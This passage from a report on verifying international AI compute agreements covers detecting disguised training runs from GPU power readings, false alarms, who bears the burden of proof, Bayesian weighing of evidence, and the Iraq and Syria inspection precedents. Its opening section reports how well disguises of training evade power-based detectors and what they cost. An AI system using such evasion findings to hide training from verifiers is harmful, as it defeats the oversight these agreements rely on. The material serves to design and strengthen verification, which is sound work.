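All three studies tested whether training can be detected when the operator tries to hide it. In the June study, the classifier recognised an average of 92% of disguised training when it hadn't seen that type of disguise before, but only 43% for the hardest type. It did far better once it had examples to learn from. The September detector, tested in the same way, caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a check for the optimiser update raised that last figure to at least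 98%. In the October simulations, the most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of these runs over a full day.

Disguising training also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a 28–69% loss in training speed, which would lengthen a 10²⁶ FLOP run on the example cluster from 58 days to between 81 and 187. The most effective disguises in the October study made the model learn less from each operation without slowing the chips. In small experiments, the model needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Even a 93% increase would extend the 58-day run to 112 days, longer than the verifier's 90-day window.

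These burdens would deter a company racing its competitors more than a patient government with spare chips. They are also uncertain, because the October experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters and tested only the disguises the researchers thought of.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes checking whether a chip's current matches the specific work the operator declared, rather than whether it looks like training. This may be harder to evade, because disguised training would have to resemble the declared job. The paper's recordings include models generating text, which the September study lacked. However, the verifier would need reference recordings of the declared work, and these may be incomplete for a service that handles many kinds of requests.

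### Innocent loads that look like training

The October detector finds a repeating power pattern, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model:

- a chip's power-management system, which can make its power rise and fall every two or three seconds;
- a non-AI program that repeats its calculations in a similar cycle;
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals;
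- a calculation of gradients without a parameter update, which researchers sometimes use to study how a model works;
- complete training steps whose parameter updates the operator discards.

The researchers tried three classifiers, each using more information than the line detector alone. All three flagged each of the five loads in at least 97% of the simulated traces. The researchers expect that some ordinary inference could also be flagged, such as servers that only process prompts, or large batches of evaluations. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the kind of inference they simulated, and the rate at a real facility could be much higher.

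A better meter would help with some of these loads but not all. Training steps whose updates are discarded involve the same computation as ordinary training, so they produce the same power readings at any level of detail. An honest operator is unlikely to run such steps for long, and a dishonest one gains nothing from imitating the activity it wants to hide, so the other loads are a bigger practical concern.

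Power management should obscure training less on a large cluster. Each chip's power-management cycle runs independently, so the combined swing from N chips should grow with √N, while the synchronised swing from training grows with N. On 50,000 chips, the training swing would be about 220 times larger relative to the power-management swing than on one chip.

For other loads, the verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave observatories do for interference from their own equipment. The verifier would need access to the site to make the list and should keep it secret, because a dishonest operator could exploit it.

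### Which explanations the readings can test

| Explanation | What the readings can test | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were idle | Whether they were computing | Why nobody used them |
| They ran scientific computing | Whether the work behaved like training | What a neural network was learning |
| They ran inference | Whether they were also training | Whether someone later trained on the outputs |
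| They did research, or the run failed | When training took place and for how long | What the run was for and whether it succeeded |
| The cluster changed its purpose | When the type of work changed | Who was using the chips |

These methods are most useful for checking claims of inference, because the three studies focused mainly on separating inference from training. They are less convincing for scientific computing. In many simulations, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data at every step, so power readings from a facility meter could show the same rhythm as training. The built-in readings used in the June study look more promising here, because that study included 65 runs of scientific workloads.

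A continuous record could show when a cluster changed use if the operator's documents leave the date unclear. In the earlier example, whether the cluster could have passed the threshold depended on whether training stopped on 10 May or 20 May. A detector that works on five-minute periods could easily distinguish the two dates, provided the site doesn't smooth its power use and the new work doesn't produce a similar power pattern.

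The rules usually concern the size of a training run, which the October detector doesn't measure. A site with permission to fine-tune small models would trigger it without breaking the rules. Attempts at compute accounting from power show that total energy is an unreliable guide to a run's size, but the verifier can use how long training lasted instead. If a reliable record showed training on only 20 of the 90 days, the example cluster could have completed at most 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at 50% utilisation, well below 10²⁶.

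Power readings cannot show that a training run failed, because a run in which the model learns nothing goes through the same steps and uses the same energy as one in which it learns a great deal. The readings can support part of the operator's account, because crashes and restarts should appear as interruptions that match the engineers' logbook.

All this requires readings from the period in dispute. If each of 50,000 chips recorded its nine built-in readings once a second, 90 days of data would take up about 14 terabytes at four bytes per reading. A single facility meter that takes two readings a second would need only about 62 megabytes over the same period, so an operator would have no good reason to delete its readings.

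## Deciding whether to accept an explanation

An operator can rarely prove its explanation for every disputed hour. The cluster may have had no meters at the time, staff may have deleted files, and several of the best tests exist only as designs. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on who must prove an explanation (the burden of proof), how convincing the evidence must be (the standard of proof), and what happens if the explanation remains unproved.

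The verifier has to decide whether the explanation is true, not whether the operator lied. Suppose an operator reports that 10,000 chips were idle, unaware that one of its teams was training a model on them. The verifier should reject the explanation because it is false. Dishonesty might justify a heavier penalty later, but it is harder to prove, and the chip-hours are unexplained whether or not the operator lied.

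### Who has to prove it

The operator controls the machines, the logs and the staff, so it can usually show what its chips did far more easily than the verifier can show what they didn't do. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the operator. But nobody can rule out every conceivable hidden job, and a hostile verifier could keep asking for more documents forever.

Dividing the burden of proof would reduce this problem. The verifier would first have to show that the discrepancy exceeds its own measurement errors and is large enough to include a training run above the threshold. The operator would then have to produce evidence from a list both sides had agreed on beforehand. If it refuses, Baker and colleagues note, the verifier could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option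 seems safer, because the verifier can act on the refusal without claiming to know how the chips were used.

The EU's AI Act shifts the burden in a similar way for models above its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which it presumes pose systemic risk. When a company notifies the Commission of such a model, it can contest the presumption with substantiated arguments that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the arguments are too weak, the presumption stands, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the company must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

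Under the Act, a company rebuts the presumption by arguing about the model's risk. If it thinks its run took only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would instead argue that the presumption never applied. A compute agreement could use a similar procedure for unexplained chip-hours. It could presume undeclared training whenever those chip-hours, at the highest plausible utilisation, would be enough for a run above the threshold. The operator could rebut this by accounting for enough of the chip-hours that the rest could not contain such a run.

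The Commission doesn't appear to have published any decision on a rebuttal by early December 2026, so it is unclear how much evidence would be enough. Its enforcement powers are only four months old. As Martino Lena describes, they let it request corrective measures and run its own evaluations, so it could test a company's arguments instead of taking them on trust.

Under draft EU procedural rules, companies in such disputes could see the case file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The advisers could help an operator answer the evidence without passing on other companies' secrets. The draft would also restart the five-year time limit on fines after any of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total. A company that expects to have to prove something would be wise to keep its records for ten years.

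### How convincing the evidence must be

Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier's conclusions will be probabilistic. It might conclude, for example, that an operator is 90% likely to be compliant. The verifier can update such a figure with each new piece of evidence using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from a violator ÷ chance of this result from an honest operator).

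Suppose 2% of clusters like the one in question hide a training run, so the odds that this one does are 1 to 49. The verifier applies a power test that, at the rates from the October simulations, detects 96% of hidden training and wrongly flags 1% of honest clusters. A flag multiplies the odds by 96, to about 2 to 1. The verifier then re-executes a sample of the declared work. Assume that honest operators pass this check 95% of the time and violators pass it 10% of the time. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 such clusters.

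| Evidence so far | Clusters hiding training | Honest clusters | Chance of hidden training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged | 192 | 98 | 66% |
| Flagged, then passed re-execution | 19 | 93 | 17% |
| Flagged, then failed re-execution | 173 | 5 | 97% |

About a third of the flagged clusters are honest even though the test is very accurate, because honest clusters are much more common than dishonest ones. Passing re-execution greatly reduces suspicion of an operator, but the suspicion remains much higher than before the flag.

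These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 0.2% of clusters hid training, a flagged cluster would have a 16% chance of hiding it. If 10% did, the chance would be 91%. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, so the two sides will probably disagree about it. Inspecting some clusters at random would gradually give them a better estimate.

The chance of a violation also doesn't determine what the verifier should do. Common-law courts decide most civil cases on whether a claim is more likely than not, and require much stronger proof in criminal cases because a wrongful conviction is so harmful. A verifier could apply the same idea by taking a measure if

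p > h ÷ (h + m),

where p is the chance of a violation, h is the harm the measure would do to an honest operator, and m is the harm of not taking it against a violator. If m is four times h, the verifier should act when p is above 20%. Asking for a document does almost no harm, so a slight suspicion is enough. Switching off a cluster needs much better evidence.

#### Repeated readings of the same cause

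The power test uses five minutes of data, so a verifier could run it 288 times a day. If two flags were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of hidden training by 96, bringing them to 188 to 1, or a 99.5% chance.

This calculation is correct only if the second reading is independent of the first. An honest cluster usually triggers the test for a reason, such as inference requests arriving at regular intervals, that will probably still be present five minutes later. If 90% of the 98 honest clusters were flagged again, along with 96% of the 192 violators, the chance that a flagged cluster is a violator would rise only from 66% to 68%, and even hundreds of further flags would add almost nothing.

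Passing re-execution a second time on the same kind of sample should reassure the verifier much less than the first pass did, because a violator that passes may have found a trick that works every time.

The verifier should instead look for evidence with different weaknesses, such as network traffic or customers' invoices. The verifier could also test the innocent cause. For example, an operator that blames regular inference requests could replay them on a few servers while the verifier watches the meter. If the rhythm doesn't appear, the explanation is probably false. Seeing the rhythm would show only that the explanation is possible, because the operator could also have been training.

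### Iraq's missing records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disclose its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes and to destroy the weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them without supervision. It later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because it hadn't expected to have to prove it to anyone.

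The UN inspectors (UNSCOM) described the result in a report circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999). Iraq said it had destroyed over 500 tonnes of missile propellant but supplied no inventory. The inspectors found no remains of some 50 warheads that Iraq said it had blown up. Iraq also said it had "lost" 550 shells of mustard agent, and that the agent would by then be too degraded to matter. The inspectors recovered a dozen similar shells and found the agent still 94% to 97% pure.

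In August 1998, Iraq demanded that the inspectors either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. The inspectors refused this reversal of the burden of proof because Iraq controlled "access to the most fundamental information". Experience supported this refusal, as they had accepted many of Iraq's declarations at face value until 1995, when a senior official's defection led to the release of a large cache of documents and they had to revise several favourable conclusions. Iraq had also often said that documents no longer existed, but inspectors later found them or Iraq produced them.

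The gaps remained when a successor body, UNMOVIC, took over. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, dated 6 March 2003, runs to 173 pages. That month its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that interviews might provide evidence where documents were missing (speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute). Iraq had just supplied the names of many people who took part in the destruction. Two weeks after that document's date, a US-led coalition invaded, largely on the ground that Iraq still had banned weapons.

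Iraq had lied about a great deal, but its central claim was largely true because it had no significant stocks of weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by 1996, according to PBS's *Report Shows No WMD in Iraq*.

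The inspectors were right to make Iraq prove its account and to refuse to certify it without that proof. But they were wrong to write in 1999 that Iraq's failure to resolve the main issues would point to "more ominous explanations" for other gaps. Iraq couldn't prove much of its account because it had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons.

### Syria's uranium particles

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in September 2007. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples there in June 2008 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site. In a letter quoted by the IAEA (2008), it called uranium in the Israeli missiles the "only explanation" for the particles.

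Inspectors could test Syria's missile explanation, unlike Iraq's account, because uranium in munitions is generally depleted uranium, which is what remains after enrichment. A senior UN official said the samples contained none, Arms Control Today reported. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009), the IAEA gave the explanation a "low probability" because the particles had the wrong isotopes, chemistry and shape.

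The agency also gave Syria ways to support its claim. It asked to sample the debris and any salvaged equipment, and asked Israel about the munitions. Israel denied being the source but didn't detail what the munitions contained. Syria argued that it owed no further information about a military site. The agency replied that the safeguards agreement made no exception for military sites, and offered "managed access", which would protect military secrets. The IAEA reported that by that November Syria had supplied nothing to support the missile explanation.

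The agency found similar particles at a small research reactor that Syria had declared. Syria said they came from reference materials used there, but samples of those materials didn't support this. Syria then suggested other sources, including a uranium compound it had never declared, and the agency arranged to sample them. An operator's second explanation may likewise be true and still reveal something else the operator failed to declare.

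Disproving the missile explanation didn't prove that the building was a reactor. The agency also relied on satellite images and Syria's purchases of equipment. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, as the IAEA recalled in a 2024 report of the same title. Its director general at the time said Syria had been given ample time to cooperate and that the agency had enough information to decide without its help (World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*). The agency's board then found Syria in non-compliance. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), the finding covered both the secret construction and the failure to provide required information.

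That conclusion held up after the Assad government fell and the new authorities gave inspectors access. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction. It also verified about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the design was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons but that "intentions cannot be judged" (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The agency didn't need to know Syria's intentions to establish that it should have declared the reactor.

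### Deleted logs

An operator that says it deleted its logs is in much the same position as Iraq. The deletion is not strong evidence for or against its account. Suppose 30% of honest operators and 60% of violators would have deleted the logs by the time anyone asked. The deletion would then raise a 2% chance of hidden training to only about 4%.

A missing log is stronger evidence of a violation when operators have a clear duty to keep logs. If that duty meant only 2% of honest operators lost their logs, while 60% of violators still deleted theirs, the chance that an operator with a missing log was a violator would rise to 38%. The verifier would still need other evidence, because an operator can break a clear duty and still be telling the truth. Iraq was required to destroy its weapons under supervision and didn't, but its claim to have destroyed them was mostly true.

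The Syrian case suggests looking for that evidence outside the log. An explanation of what the chips did implies physical traces elsewhere, such as a low electricity bill or a supplier's records of replacement parts. If a verifier finds traces that contradict the explanation, it can reject the explanation without the log. If the traces fit, or none survive, the verifier should leave the hours uncredited in the compute accounts but not accuse the operator of training.

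Operators may also have promised to delete some data. For example, some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their prompts kept. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting sensitive data after a short time, perhaps days, if no discrepancy appears. The verifier could also pick hashes at random, without seeing the data behind them, and have the operator keep only the matching records. Cost is a weak reason for deletion, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference.

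### Evidence for each explanation

An agreement could specify in advance what evidence an operator must produce for each explanation. The table lists suggested minimums. The evidence should cover enough chip-hours that the remaining ones couldn't contain a run above the threshold.

| Explanation | Minimum evidence | Finding that would refute it | Likely innocent cause of missing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
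| The chips were idle | Continuous power readings near a measured idle baseline, or intact seals on unpowered racks | Power well above the baseline during the claimed hours | Nobody had fitted meters or seals |
| They ran scientific computing | Project records that predate the dispute, and successful re-runs of sampled intervals | The declared code can't produce the saved results, or it trains a neural network | The work is classified |
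| They ran inference | Successful re-runs of sampled outputs, and enough documented tokens to fill the time | The parameters kept changing, or the outputs went into training data | The operator had promised customers to delete their prompts |
| They did research, or the run failed | Job records, surviving checkpoints, and loss curves or fault reports | Several "separate" runs share parameters, or a later model started from the "failed" one | Engineers deleted checkpoints to free storage |
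| The cluster changed its purpose | A dated contract, the last training job, and power readings from before and after | Training continued after the claimed date | The previous owner kept the records |

For research and failed runs, a refutation depends on the counting rule, and the table assumes a reuse test.

### Responses to inconclusive evidence

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity, starting with a request for clarification. They cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal with ambiguities promptly. The ABM Treaty had such a commission, but the two sides still argued for years over the Krasnoyarsk radar, so requests should have deadlines. A clarification can resolve honest mistakes, such as a job list that omits restarted runs, with almost no effort.

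If doubts remain, the verifier can start a focused investigation, applying its ordinary methods more intensively to the suspect cluster, for example by sampling more jobs, interviewing more staff or running new tests. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility re-establish its entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives operators a reason to keep good records, but it could also tempt a rival to open investigations merely to cause disruption. Allowing investigations only when the discrepancy exceeds an agreed size would limit this.

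The verifier could then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. Confidential tests would ordinarily output only one bit, showing whether the operator had complied. More output could clarify a result, but even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some training data. More people could also inspect the declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees. In the most serious cases, the verifier itself could read the operator's code. Managed access of the kind the IAEA offered Syria would be a sensible intermediate step.

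In extreme cases, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. The operator should first save the contents of the chips' memory, because cutting the power erases them. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, pausing the worked example's 50,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $25 million to $50 million. A pause stops any violation in progress on the declared clusters, but it can't recover a model that the operator has already copied or stop training on a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, which would make a pause harder to abuse.

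The last response is a partial penalty, or a full penalty applied with some probability. It is meant to deter an operator from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. An operator with five clusters could leave 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained at each, which is too little to justify a full penalty at any one cluster but enough in total for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But this response would also penalize honest operators. If the verifier fined every cluster with a 17% chance of hidden training, five in six of the operators it fined would be innocent. Adding up unexplained compute across an operator's clusters would address the same problem more fairly.

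Some cases will never be resolved, because the evidence no longer exists. UNMOVIC expected this in Iraq and proposed that stronger monitoring in future could partly compensate. An operator that can't account for its 90 days could be required to install meters, send nightly hashes of its logs, and prove where the parameters and training data of its next models came from. These measures would make a model trained in secret during that time much harder to use, though they wouldn't reveal what happened.
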